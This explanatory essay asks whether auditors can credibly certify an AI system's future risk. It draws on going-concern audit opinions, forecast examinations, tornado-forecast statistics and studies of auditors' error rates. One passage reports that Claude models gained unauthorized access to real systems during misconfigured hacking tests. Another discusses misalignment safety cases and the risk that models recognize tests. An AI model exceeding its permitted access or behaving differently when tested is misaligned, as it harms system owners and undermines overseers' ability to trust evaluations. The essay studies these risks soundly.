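# Can auditors credibly certify an AI system's future risk level?

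## What auditors do and when they speak about the future

In an audit, an independent accountant examines the accounts that a company's managers have prepared for the year just ended and publishes an opinion on whether they follow the accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. Nearly all of this work concerns the past, but accountants also report on the future in two established cases. They warn when they doubt that a company will stay in business over the coming year or so, and they report on whether a company's financial forecast rests on supported assumptions. Both cases bear on a newer proposal that outside assessors should vouch for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, because certifying that a system will remain safe after release is also a statement about the future.

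### Attestation

Audits are one type of the work that accountants call attestation or assurance. Suppose a manufacturer publishes its carbon emissions for the year. The manufacturer is the responsible party because it makes the claim and answers for it. An independent practitioner, usually an accountant, tests the figure against criteria, here the rules for measuring and reporting emissions. The practitioner then issues a written report, which helps users such as investors or large customers decide how far to trust the figure. The main international standard for such work, reprinted as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), defines the purpose as increasing the confidence of intended users other than the responsible party.

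Either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner, who must demonstrate independence in both cases. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says that if a company plans to put the report on its website, where anyone may read it, the practitioner should accept the work only if they can identify a typical user. Otherwise, it may be impossible to judge whether the criteria suit the needs of those who will rely on the report.

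In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. Its general standard for attestation, *AT Section 101*, requires the responsible party to accept responsibility for its claim and not to base it solely on the practitioner's tests. The criteria used to judge the claim must be unbiased, relevant, and complete enough to omit nothing that would change the conclusion. They must also be precise enough that competent people applying them to the same subject would ordinarily arrive at similar measurements. Two companies may reasonably choose different criteria for the same thing. For example, one might measure customer satisfaction by whether it resolved every complaint, and another by how many customers bought again within three months. But if the criteria are too vague for competent people to get consistent results, the practitioner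 should decline the work altogether rather than offer a lighter check.

Attestation can also cover the future. The PCAOB lists future performance among the subjects a practitioner may report on, along with systems, processes and behavior. It treats forecasts as "soft information", for which the range of reasonable estimates is wider than for hard data such as the return on a portfolio.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

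Practitioners offer two levels of confidence, which differ in how much work they do and how much engagement risk they accept. Engagement risk is the chance that the practitioner approves information that is materially misstated, meaning wrong by enough to influence a reasonable reader. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces this risk to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, for example that the emissions figure follows the rulebook. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2022), a US body that represents audit firms, describes this level of assurance as "high but not absolute" and says it is the same as in an ordinary audit of accounts.

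Limited assurance leaves more risk in place, and the conclusion takes a negative form: on the work done, nothing has come to the practitioner's attention to suggest that the figure is materially wrong. In the American version, which the PCAOB calls a review, the practitioner mostly asks questions and checks whether the numbers are consistent with one another. A fuller examination adds inspection, observation and confirmation from outsiders. The *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's guide to checking companies' sustainability reports, explains how the two can converge. Under the guide, a practitioner giving limited assurance who finds something suspicious must investigate until the evidence settles whether the information is likely to be misstated.

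Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because practitioners test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The definitions also attach no percentage to either level of assurance. Practitioners use professional judgment to decide how low the risk must be in the circumstances, so a reader can infer from "reasonable assurance" how thorough the work was meant to be, but not how often such reports turn out wrong. Engagement risk also covers only the approval of a bad claim and not the rejection of a good one, which matters a good deal when the practitioner's job is to issue warnings.

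### Two reports on the future

Companies ordinarily prepare their accounts on the assumption that they are going concerns, businesses that will keep operating and pay their debts as they fall due. The auditor has to consider whether that assumption is in serious doubt. Repeated losses, a loan default or the departure of a main customer may raise the question, and the auditor then looks at what the managers plan to do, such as sell assets or borrow, and how likely the plan is to work. If substantial doubt remains, the auditor adds a paragraph saying so, and the report is called a going-concern opinion. A report without such a paragraph is called a clean report. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2415*, the horizon, or the future period the statement covers, is at most one year from the date of the accounts. Auditors finish their reports after that date, so readers get less than a year. The IAASB (2025)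 has adopted a longer horizon of at least twelve months from the date the accounts are approved, for accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026.

A forecast examination starts from someone else's prediction. A hospital selling bonds to fund a new wing may forecast its finances and list the assumptions behind the forecast. An accountant then evaluates the forecast's preparation, its presentation and the evidence for its assumptions. A model report in the PCAOB's *AT Section 301* concerns a company whose sales forecast assumed that its defense contracts would continue at their current level. The contracts were about to expire, nobody was negotiating new ones, and the government had already hired another supplier. In such a case the accountant has to give an adverse opinion. If the assumptions are supported, the accountant reports that they provide a reasonable basis for the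 forecast, warns that actual results will usually differ, and disclaims any duty to update the report. The opinion concerns the quality of the forecast on the day the accountant finished work, so a forecast that passes the examination can still be far from the actual results.

### Two ways for a warning to be wrong

The vocabulary for judging such statements is easiest to learn from the weather. In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began to issue tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. CAWCR, an Australian center for weather and climate research, uses the results as a teaching example:

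| | Tornado followed | No tornado followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

A false alarm, or Type I error, is a warning after which the predicted event does not occur within the period. Of Finley's 100 tornado warnings, 72 were false alarms. A Type II error is an event that no warning preceded. It is called a missed failure when the event is the collapse of a company or a serious accident with an AI system. Finley missed 23 of 51 tornadoes, or 45%. The false alarm percentage depends on the denominator. Finley's 72 false alarms were 72% of his warnings but only 2.6% of the occasions without a tornado, so a forecaster could look better by quoting the second figure.

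The base rate is how often the event happens in the whole population. Here it was 51 in 2,803, or 1.8%. Finley claimed an overall accuracy of more than 95%, and the table shows that 96.6% of the forecasts were correct. A critic replied that anyone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. That forecaster would have missed all 51 tornadoes. Overall accuracy is almost useless as a measure of skill when the event is rare.

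Rare events are also harder to warn about accurately. Suppose tornadoes had been ten times rarer and Finley had forecast them with the same skill, catching 55% of them and raising a false alarm on 2.6% of quiet occasions. The number of false alarms would have barely changed, because nearly every occasion was already quiet, but his successful warnings would have fallen from 28 to about 3. About 96% of his warnings would then have been false.

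The choice of horizon also affects how many warnings count as correct. Finley forecast twice a day with a horizon of hours, so a warning counted as a false alarm if the tornado struck just after the period ended. With a horizon of a month, far more of the warnings would have come true, but they would have been of little use because people can't stay in a shelter that long.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much harm false alarms and missed events do. The US National Weather Service aims to keep false alarms to no more than 71% of its tornado warnings, and to cover at least 72% of the average tornado's path with a warning. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) found in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* that the service had met its false alarm goal in nine of the last twelve years but had consistently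 fallen short on detection. Tolerating so many false alarms is reasonable because a needless warning sends people to shelter for a short time, while a missed tornado may kill them. An auditor's false alarm can make it harder for a company to borrow money and keep its customers, so there is no reason to expect auditors to balance the two errors in the same way.

### A certificate for an AI system

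An AI safety certificate would be an assessor's public statement that a named AI system's risk is, or will stay, below a stated level. The roles in an attestation engagement carry over fairly easily. The developer, the company that builds the system and decides on its release, is the responsible party and claims that the system is safe enough. The assessor, any outside body that tests or audits the system or its developer, is the practitioner. The criteria are harder to supply, because competent assessors using them would have to reach similar answers on questions such as how likely a system is to help a criminal carry out a cyberattack.

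*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent proposal for outside scrutiny of this kind. They want independent auditors with access to confidential information to verify what the leading developers claim about safety and security, and they grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They describe several groups that need such audits, so a certificate would have very different readers. Policymakers need a way to find out whether promised safeguards exist. Some insurers exclude harms caused by AI altogether because the risks are new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic, and audits could supply the data they need to offer cover. Businesses and government agencies that want to use an AI system would rather share one good assessment than each attempt their own, and they worry that a court may later judge their decision negligent.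 Members of the public bear many of the consequences and have little means of examining the systems.

Much of what these readers want to know concerns the present, and an assessor with enough access could try to establish it in the way an auditor checks accounts. The words "will stay" are the problem, because an AI system, unlike last year's revenue, changes after the auditor signs the report. Its developer adjusts the underlying model and the software around it, and people find new uses for it or connect it to tools that let it act with less supervision. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings can be correct on the day the auditor reaches them and partly misleading a few days or weeks later. A test provides evidence about the current system under the test's conditions, but next year's risk depends partly on decisions that nobody has made yet.

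An assessor who certified an AI system's future risk would also have to claim more than accountants do in either of their reports. A going-concern opinion is a warning, and the PCAOB tells readers not to take a clean report as assurance that the company will survive. In a forecast examination, the accountant vouches for the assumptions but not the outcome. An assessor who certifies that an AI system will stay below a given level of risk is predicting a good outcome, and the error readers have most to fear is a missed failure. The base rate of the worst failures is unknown. If catastrophes are rare, an assessor could, like the forecaster who always said "no tornado", certify every system without examining any and go years without a visible mistake.

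The question of whether auditors can credibly certify future risk is therefore too loose to answer until it specifies to whom the certificate must be credible, what it covers, how long it lasts, and its known error rate. An insurer needs a frequency to set a premium, while a regulator deciding whether to allow a release may need only good grounds for thinking that the risk is under a legal limit. "Safe" has to refer to a particular version of a particular system and a particular kind of harm. Certifying a system for a month is different from certifying it for a year, and readers can judge either certificate only if they know how often similar ones have failed.

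## What kinds of statement about the future can be attested

An accountant who reports on next year is usually vouching for something that already exists, such as a company's debts or the evidence behind a forecast. Statements about the future differ in what would prove them wrong, and an inspector could make four different claims about the same dam:

| Kind of claim | Example | What would prove it false |
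|---|---|---|
| Present fact that bears on the future | The wall has no crack wider than 2 mm today | Evidence that a wider crack existed on the day of the inspection |
| Sound forecast | The owner's flood forecast uses a proper method and well-supported rainfall assumptions | An error in the method, or rainfall records that already contradicted the assumptions |
| Conditional claim | If the water stays below 40 meters this year, the wall will hold | A breach while the water is below 40 meters |
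| Outright prediction | The wall will hold this year | A breach for any reason |

If the wall breaks next month, the inspector may still have been right about the cracks. A flood twice the forecast size does not show that the forecast was unsound, because even a careful forecast can be wrong. A breach with the water at 45 meters does not test the conditional claim, because its condition was not met. Only the outright prediction makes the inspector answerable for everything that might happen to the dam, including the weather and the owner's decisions.

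Forecasters usually attach a probability to a prediction, which makes it harder to disprove. Suppose an inspector puts the chance of a breach at 1% a year for each of ten similar dams. One breach would not refute that figure, and a year without one would barely support it. If the dams fail independently, the chance of a year without a breach is about 90% if the inspector is right, and still about 60% if the true risk is 5% per dam. Exposing a bad forecaster therefore takes a long record of similar predictions. Even a long record can't test a forecast that calls the risk "low" without giving a number.

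### The going-concern standards

The American rule on going-concern opinions dates from 1988, when the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, issued Statement on Auditing Standards No. 59 (SAS 59). Auditors previously had to consider a company's survival only if they came across evidence against it, but SAS 59 made them evaluate it in every audit. O'Reilly's *AU 341*, a guide to the AICPA's rules, lists SAS 59 and three later statements as the source of the going-concern section. The PCAOB's AS 2415, which governs audits of listed companies today, still carries the AICPA's copyright and a start date of January 1, 1989.

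Auditors who follow AS 2415 begin with conditions that exist by the date of their report. They need not design any test solely to look for signs of collapse, because the PCAOB expects ordinary audit work, such as reading board minutes and checking whether the company has kept to its loan terms, to reveal them. If the company's rescue plan depends on a forecast, the auditor also has to check the support for the forecast's main assumptions, especially any that break with past trends, and compare the managers' earlier forecasts with what happened.

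An auditor may not use conditional language in the going-concern paragraph, such as writing that there is substantial doubt unless the company obtains financial support. The auditor has to decide whether the doubt exists now, so readers don't have to guess how likely the support is. The PCAOB also says that the auditor "is not responsible for predicting future conditions or events", and that a company's collapse within the year does not in itself show that the audit was poor.

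This disclaimer fits awkwardly with the work the same standard requires. An auditor who weighs the managers' plans and concludes that a bank will probably renew a loan has made a prediction, even though readers see only whether the auditor has substantial doubt. In the model wording, the auditor cites recurring losses and a net capital deficiency (the company owes more than it owns) and writes that these raise substantial doubt. If the company survives, the losses were still real and the doubt may still have been reasonable, so survival does not make the opinion a mistake under the auditors' own rules. Calling it a false alarm judges it as a prediction, which is fair only because lenders and investors use it as one.

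In 2014 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules, put the same question to managers in its Accounting Standards Update 2014-15. The FASB's definition of substantial doubt is closer to a prediction. Substantial doubt exists when the company will probably be unable to pay its debts as they fall due within a year of issuing its accounts. *Going‐Concern Reporting Now an Accounting Requirement* identifies two main differences from the auditing rules. Managers have to look further ahead, and they may have to disclose their deliberations even when they conclude that there is no substantial doubt. If a company dates its accounts December 31 and issues them on March 15, its managers must consider a large loan due the following February, but the auditor's horizon under AS 2415 ends before then.

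The PCAOB chose not to close this difference at the time. Less than a month after the FASB's update, it issued an alert that kept auditors' existing trigger for going-concern opinions in place, as Orenstein's *PCAOB Leaves No Doubt About Going Concern* reported. Auditors of listed companies therefore assess the managers' evaluation when checking that the accounts contain the required disclosures, and also make their own evaluation under AS 2415, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *Going Concern Management and Auditor Responsibilities* (2020). The AICPA, which sets the rules for audits of unlisted companies, instead issued SAS 132 in February 2017, which O'Reilly's *AU-C 570* describes as designed to converge with the FASB's requirements. The PCAOB has since opened a project on how to revise AS 2415.

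Many other countries use international standards, which are about to change. A company whose financial year is the calendar year will receive its first annual audit report under the IAASB's *ISA 570 (Revised 2024), Going Concern* (2025) in early 2028. The standard requires every such report to have a separate section titled "Going Concern" or, if the company's survival is in serious doubt, "Material Uncertainty Related to Going Concern". In a clean report, the auditor will have to state that the managers were right to prepare the accounts on a going-concern basis and that the audit evidence revealed no material uncertainty about the company's survival.

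The revision will also require auditors to identify warning signs before they consider managers' plans for dealing with them, according to Ciferi, a vendor that writes for auditors. At present, a company that has broken its loan terms can look like a low risk because it intends to refinance. Under the revision, the auditor will first record the breach as a present fact, then assess whether the refinancing plan is sound.

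The required statement makes auditors report a finding where they would otherwise say nothing, but the finding still concerns what they had discovered by the date of the report. The existing ISA 570, like AS 2415, disclaims any prediction or guarantee that a company will survive.

### The forecast standards

Accountants who examine forecasts vouch for the second kind of claim in the table. The AICPA's current standard for this work, AT-C 305, calls for the same kind of opinion as the PCAOB's AT Section 301. Under the international standard, ISAE 3400, the accountant states positively that the managers prepared the forecast properly from their assumptions, but reports only that nothing came to light to suggest the assumptions are unreasonable. An accountant can check a forecast's arithmetic by recalculating it, but the evidence for next year's sales is partly speculative.

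AT-C 305 and ISAE 3400 both require a warning that actual results may differ from the forecast, and ISAE 3400 adds that an auditor is not in a position to give an opinion on whether the forecast results will be achieved. An accountant should object to a forecast that managers merely guessed, even though it might turn out to be right. Whether an examination makes forecasts more accurate is a separate, empirical question.

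The standards also cover projections, which rest on an assumption that managers do not necessarily expect to come true. A company might project its finances on the assumption that a bank lends it the money for a new factory. Under the American model wording, the accountant vouches for the reasoning from the loan to the figures, but warns that results will usually differ from the projection even if the company gets the loan. Accountants thus have a settled way to report on "what if" reasoning, but neither standard has them promise that the outcome will fall within stated limits.

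### Why readers hear a prediction

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors accept as their job. The gap has persisted despite careful drafting of auditing standards. In 1988, the AICPA issued SAS 59 as one of nine standards meant to narrow it. The IAASB (2025) released its revised standard 37 years later, again in response to corporate failures that had raised questions about auditors' responsibilities. Accounting Academy, a South African website for accountants, listed a narrower expectation gap among the revised standard's benefits.

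When a company fails soon after a clean audit report, the auditor's judgment is open to dispute. Ciferi cites Carillion, a British construction company that collapsed in 2018 within months of a clean report, and Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023 about two weeks after its auditor issued a report that raised no going-concern doubt. The bank's auditor could argue that the report described the evidence on the day of signing, before the bank run, while a depositor could argue that the bank was already exposed to a run. Both positions are possible under the standards because "substantial doubt" is a judgment, and a collapse alone does not show whether that judgment was wrong.

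When an auditor gives no warning, that is some evidence that the company will survive, whatever the standard tells readers to conclude. The auditor sees loan agreements and board minutes that outsiders do not, and has a duty to consider whether the company will survive and to publish any substantial doubt. A disclaimer can limit what the auditor is responsible for, but it doesn't make the lack of a warning less informative. Auditors have often treated the expectation gap as a misunderstanding that clearer explanations could cure, but readers have good reason to draw some assurance from an audit report without a warning.

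Readers also have little use for the narrower claims on their own. A bank deciding on a three-year loan wants to know whether it will be repaid. If the audit report contains only present facts and a judgment about them, the bank has to make the prediction itself, and it may later remember that prediction as the auditor's.

### What developers claim about their AI systems

Developers of AI systems publish all four kinds of claim, often in the same document. On November 9, 2026, the US developer Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as the form for all users, with strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical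 and biological weapons. According to MCNAIR, which used public evidence to review the same judgment for the previous version, a model crosses CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely specialized experts needed to design and deploy a novel weapon.

Anthropic's judgment is a claim about the present, namely what the model could do for such a team in November. The evidence came largely from trials in which people worked on demanding scientific scenarios with the model's help. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results at length from Anthropic's system card, its published assessment of the model. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare earths. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions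 without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

Showing that Mythos 5.2, as released, could replace the specialists would prove the judgment false, but it is much less clear which trial result would have done so. Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these system cards, agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. If nobody fixes a cut-off in advance, two competent assessors can disagree about a feasibility score of 3, and accountants decline work when the criteria allow such disagreement. Confidence in the conclusion had also been falling. In June Anthropic described the same finding for Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for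 previous models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, again placed the model below the threshold, with some uncertainty.

A present fact can also be hard to attest because outsiders cannot easily check the evidence for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model released in April, concluded that the model could not yet automate AI research. Anthropic based this conclusion mainly on the experience of staff who had used the model extensively in their daily work and did not find it close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. It acknowledged that the conclusion was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". An outside assessor could interview the staff but could not repeat their months of experience, so the claim might be unsuitable for an independent opinion even if it were true and well founded.

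Developers make conditional claims whenever safety depends on a safeguard or on how people use a system. Anthropic, for example, tests its models' hacking skills in simulated networks without the safeguards that protect released models, which is reasonable as long as the models cannot reach real computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when they could. An outside partner had built the tests, a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet, and Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems after being told that they were in a simulation. A claim that the tests were safe if isolated would still have been true in all four cases, but it would not have helped the owners of those systems. An assessor who attests to a conditional claim therefore needs to ask who checks the condition, and how often.

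The investigation also shows how a search limits a claim about present facts. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, records of what the models did in tests, and found three incidents. The scan had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and Anthropic later found the fourth incident in these. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases of similar severity. That conclusion resembles limited assurance, because its strength depends on how likely the search was to detect any such case.

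### A safety case taken apart

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways have long relied on safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) takes this form. Its longest argument has eight numbered claims and concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

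Anthropic's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning dangerous abilities that they conceal. This claim is about the present, though the fact is hard to observe. Another claim is about method. Anthropic believes its threat modeling covers enough of the ways harm could occur. Several claims are conditional. For example, Anthropic considers it "somewhat likely" that other defenses would prevent a catastrophe if a model had a pervasive misalignment that nobody had found. Others are outright predictions expressed as probabilities, such as the claim that expected harm from known misalignment is low.

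The strongest of these claims depends on how weaker ones combine. Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It offers four lines of support, including experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests, and says each alone would support only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger wording is justified if the four lines are at least partly independent, but combining them adds much less support if several share a flaw. Anthropic's list of limitations includes one possible shared flaw, which is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

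An outside assessor could attest to parts of this argument under something like the accountants' rules. The assessor could check that the tests took place and produced the reported results, and examine whether the evidence supports the assumptions. No accounting standard offers a model for attesting to the final step, the prediction that the risk is low.

Verbal grades make that step even harder to check. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its Mythos 5 system card, which had rated alignment risk "low" while the body rated it "very low". By September, the grade was "low" in the card for Mythos 5.1. The change may reflect a careful reassessment, but an outsider could not have determined from any event in the intervening months which word was right. Such grades are becoming more common as Anthropic's policy moves from present facts toward predictions. *Section 2*, an online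 summary of the Mythos Preview card, notes that Anthropic's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold and more on overall assessments of risk.

### A true statement that readers take for a promise

Even if Anthropic was right in November that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, that is only a present fact under the scheme above. A reader may well mistake it for an outright prediction that the model will not help anyone build a novel weapon, just as a lender might make the same mistake with a clean audit report.

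This case is difficult because the judgment is about an ability. Suppose that in February someone connects the same model to new laboratory-planning software, and a team then gets the help that the threshold describes. The November judgment remains true if it covered the model with the tools and methods that testers had at the time. But if it covered whatever anyone could get the model to do, it was false from the start, although nobody could have known. That broader judgment is worded in the present tense, but an assessor could establish it only by predicting what users will invent. Auditors face the same problem when they judge a company's "ability to continue as a going concern", and they deal with it by tying their judgment to conditions known at the date of the report.

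The reader's mistake is also understandable because developers make the same leap from the present to the future. A developer assesses a model to decide how to release it, then relies on the November result for the months that the release lasts. An assessor could prevent the ambiguity by naming the version, the tools and the date of the trials. That statement would stay true, but anyone deciding whether to rely on the model next year would still have to make their own prediction.

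## How often going-concern opinions prove wrong

Anyone who wants to use an audit report as evidence about a company's survival needs to know how often companies fail after a warning and how often they fail without one. The fullest American count is in *Audit Reporting for Going-Concern Uncertainty* (2013), a review of the research by Carson, Fargher, Geiger and colleagues. They took 88,359 company-years from 2000 to 2010, counting each publicly traded company once for every year it had an audit, and looked for bankruptcies within a year. Auditors had issued 14,055 going-concern opinions, and 396 companies went bankrupt:

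| | Bankrupt within a year | Not bankrupt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going-concern opinion | 238 | 13,817 | 14,055 |
| Clean report | 158 | 74,146 | 74,304 |
| Total | 396 | 87,963 | 88,359 |

Auditors had warned about 238 of the 396 companies that went bankrupt, or 60.1%. They had also warned about 13,817 companies that did not go bankrupt, which is 15.7% of the survivors and 98.3% of all the warnings. Among companies with a warning, 1.7% went bankrupt within the year, compared with 0.45% of all companies in the data and about 0.2% of those with a clean report. A company with a warning was therefore about eight times as likely to go bankrupt as one with a clean report.

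Finley's critic could have made the same objection to going-concern opinions. An auditor who never issued one would have been right 99.6% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the actual reports, but would have missed every bankruptcy.

### What a report does to the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, separates how informative a report is from how rare bankruptcy is. The reader starts with the odds of bankruptcy before seeing the report, here 396 to 87,963, or about 1 to 222, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio. That ratio is the rate at which failing companies receive that kind of report divided by the rate at which surviving companies do.

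For a warning, the calculation is:

60.1% ÷ 15.7% ≈ 3.8

The odds of bankruptcy rise from 1 in 222 against to 1 in 58 against, which is the 1.7% in the table. For a clean report, it is:

39.9% ÷ 84.3% ≈ 0.47

The odds fall to about 1 to 469, or 0.2%. A clean report roughly halves the odds of bankruptcy, and a warning nearly quadruples them.

Finley's tornado warnings multiplied the odds of a tornado by about 21, so they were much stronger evidence than auditors' warnings of bankruptcy. But when he forecast no tornado, the odds fell only to 0.46 of their earlier level, almost exactly the effect of a clean audit report. The two were similarly reassuring mainly because their miss rates were similar: Finley missed 45% of tornadoes, and auditors missed 40% of bankruptcies. If auditors had missed only 10% of bankruptcies while warning about the same share of surviving companies, a clean report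 would have cut the odds of bankruptcy by a factor of about eight.

An AI safety certificate as informative as a clean audit report would halve the odds of the harm it covered, but nobody could calculate the resulting odds without a base rate for that harm.

### Why other counts differ

Researchers can fill in all four cells of such a table only if they follow every audited company. Many start from a list of bankruptcies and check which companies had received warnings, which reveals the missed failures but not the false alarms. Others start from the warnings and check which companies later failed, so they find the false alarms but can't count failures that came without a warning. Even among studies of the same kind, the results vary a great deal with the companies chosen and how failure is defined.

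*Are going-concern issues disclosed in audit reports associated with subsequent bankruptcy?* (2020) covers 2,921 first-time warnings in the United States between 1999 and 2015. Within one year, 16.8% of the companies went bankrupt, ten times the rate in Carson's table. Some of the gap arises because Carson's table also counts repeated warnings. If a company receives ten warnings in a row and goes bankrupt after the tenth, Carson's method counts nine false alarms and one correct warning, even though the auditor may have had good reason for doubt all along. Over 70% of warnings for the 2025 financial year repeated one from the year before, according to Ideagen's *Going concern opinions*, which draws on more than 6,700 American annual reports.

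Repeat warnings can't explain the whole gap. If 30% of Carson's 14,055 warnings (about 4,200) were new, and all 238 bankruptcies followed one of these, the bankruptcy rate after a new warning would still have been only 5.6%. The 2020 sample must also differ in the kinds of company it includes or in how it identifies a bankruptcy.

Some researchers leave out healthy companies because the auditors of those companies have no serious decision to make. This raises the base rate of failure, so a larger share of warnings come true even if auditors are no more skilled. In a group where 10% of companies fail, if a warning multiplied the odds of failure by 3.8, a company that received one would have about a 30% chance of failing. The actual figure would probably be lower, because auditors also warn many of the companies that survive in such a group.

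The rate of missed failures depends just as much on definitions. Hardies, Vandenhaute and Breesch (2018), in *An analysis of auditors' going-concern reporting accuracy in private firms*, studied 1,375 distressed Belgian companies that ceased to exist within a year of the date of their accounts. Auditors had given no warning for 69.3% of them, compared with 39.9% in Carson's American count. But a single loss was enough for a company to count as distressed, and "ceased to exist" covered mergers as well as bankruptcies. If a company had one bad year and a rival then bought and absorbed it, the auditor's clean report counted as a missed failure.

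In the Belgian records, auditors also seldom changed their view shortly before a company failed. Of the companies that had received a warning the previous year, only 5.3% got a final report without one, and 87.4% of those with a clean report the previous year got another clean one. About two-thirds of the successful warnings went to companies that already had one, so readers learned nothing new from them in the final year.

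In a 1995 study of 157 companies whose auditors had issued going-concern warnings, Nogler examined how each company's difficulties ended, not just whether it went bankrupt within a year. *Recent Changes in Auditor Going Concern Modification Resolution* (2015), a follow-up covering 1997 to 2010, distinguishes bankruptcy from recovery and from other endings, such as a takeover or a withdrawal from the stock market. Under this approach, a warning can prove justified without a bankruptcy, and can take more than a year to do so.

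Deciding which outcomes count as failures is difficult. A company that sells itself because it cannot pay its debts has arguably failed, but a takeover can also be a good result. In later work, Nogler tracked companies that had overcome doubts about their survival and found that more than 70% provided value to shareholders over the following 12 to 18 years, much like similar companies that had never received a warning. Shareholders did best when another company bought theirs. Counting every takeover as a failure would therefore overstate the accuracy of auditors' warnings.

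The way researchers count years can also distort the figures. *Auditor Expertise and Bank Failure* (2025), which covers 4,992 US bank-years from 2002 to 2023, puts false alarms at 65.2% of warnings and missed closures at 89.7%. But the 159 bank-years it classes as closed come from only 22 banks, an average of seven years each. Most of those years probably ended long before the bank closed, when a clean report would have been correct. If so, the study overstates missed failures and, by counting very early warnings as correct, understates false alarms.

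### A Dutch count with most of the reports missing

Most audited companies in the Netherlands are unlisted. Bosman's *Accountability under pressure* identified 572 bankruptcies there between 2012 and 2020 among organizations that had been legally required to have an audit in at least one of the previous three years. Only 62 had filed an audit opinion for the final year. Of those opinions, 39 contained no going-concern warning, a missed-failure rate of 63%.

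The 510 organizations without a filed opinion complicate that figure. About 81% of the bankrupt organizations had filed no accounts for the final year, compared with 10% the year before and 4% the year before that. In some cases the auditor had seen the danger but the public had not. The administrator of the fashion company Mexx reported that its auditor, Deloitte, had privately warned the managers in June 2014, more than eight months before the bankruptcy. The only accounts Mexx filed after that were unaudited. Partner Logistics, a storage company, filed draft accounts in January 2012 disclosing that its auditor was still deciding what to write about the company's survival, and it went bankrupt in June. A researcher who looks only at filed opinions cannot credit the auditors in such cases, though a creditor might have learned more from the missing report than from many clean ones.

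To estimate false alarms, Bosman took the 2,716 warnings that audit firms reported to the Dutch regulator for 2012 to 2018 and counted the bankruptcies that followed:

| Time after the date of the accounts | Bankruptcies after a warning | Running total as a share of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 20 | 0.7% |
| 12 to 24 months | 103 | 4.5% |
| 24 to 36 months | 90 | 7.8% |

By this count, about 99% of warnings were false alarms at 12 months and 92% at 36 months. The 12-month figure is harsh because the 12 months run from the date of the accounts. The bankrupt organizations that did file accounts published them 295 days after that date on average, which left about ten weeks of the first year for a published warning to come true. Five times as many bankruptcies came in the second year as in the first.

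The false alarm rates may also be somewhat too high because the two sets of figures have different sources. Audit firms told the regulator about all their warnings, but Bosman had to match bankruptcies to opinions that companies had filed publicly. If an organization received a warning, kept it private and went bankrupt, the warning could count as a false alarm. But even if all 572 bankrupt organizations had received one of those warnings in their final year, 79% of the warnings would still have been false alarms at 12 months.

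Bosman also gives a missed-failure rate of 0.03%, which counts the same 39 cases as the 63% but divides them by a different total. The 63% is their share of the 62 opinions filed for the final year before bankruptcy. The 0.03% is their share of about 138,000 clean opinions given to Dutch organizations of every kind, nearly all of which survived. Likewise, the 158 missed bankruptcies in Carson's table are 39.9% of all bankruptcies but 0.2% of clean reports.

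The lower figure measures how often bankruptcy followed a clean report, which is what a lender holding such a report wants to know. It is a poor measure of auditors' skill, because the rate would have been only about 0.3% even if auditors had never warned anyone and all 572 bankrupt organizations had filed clean reports.

### Large companies and large auditors

All these rates weight small and large companies equally, although large failures cause most of the damage. *Going Concern Modifications, CPA Firm Size, and the Enron Effect* (2008) covers 1,204 publicly traded American companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1997 and 2005. The 18 largest held 47% of the group's assets.

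Auditors give most of their warnings to small companies. Among American reports for 2025, Ideagen found warnings in 36% of those from smaller companies but only 0.3% of those from the largest class. Some difference is reasonable because large companies are usually safer, but the large companies that do collapse have often had clean reports. Twelve of the 20 largest American bankruptcies up to that time took place in 2001 and 2002, and all twelve companies had received an unqualified opinion on their last accounts. The American Bankruptcy Institute cites this as evidence of how hard prediction is.

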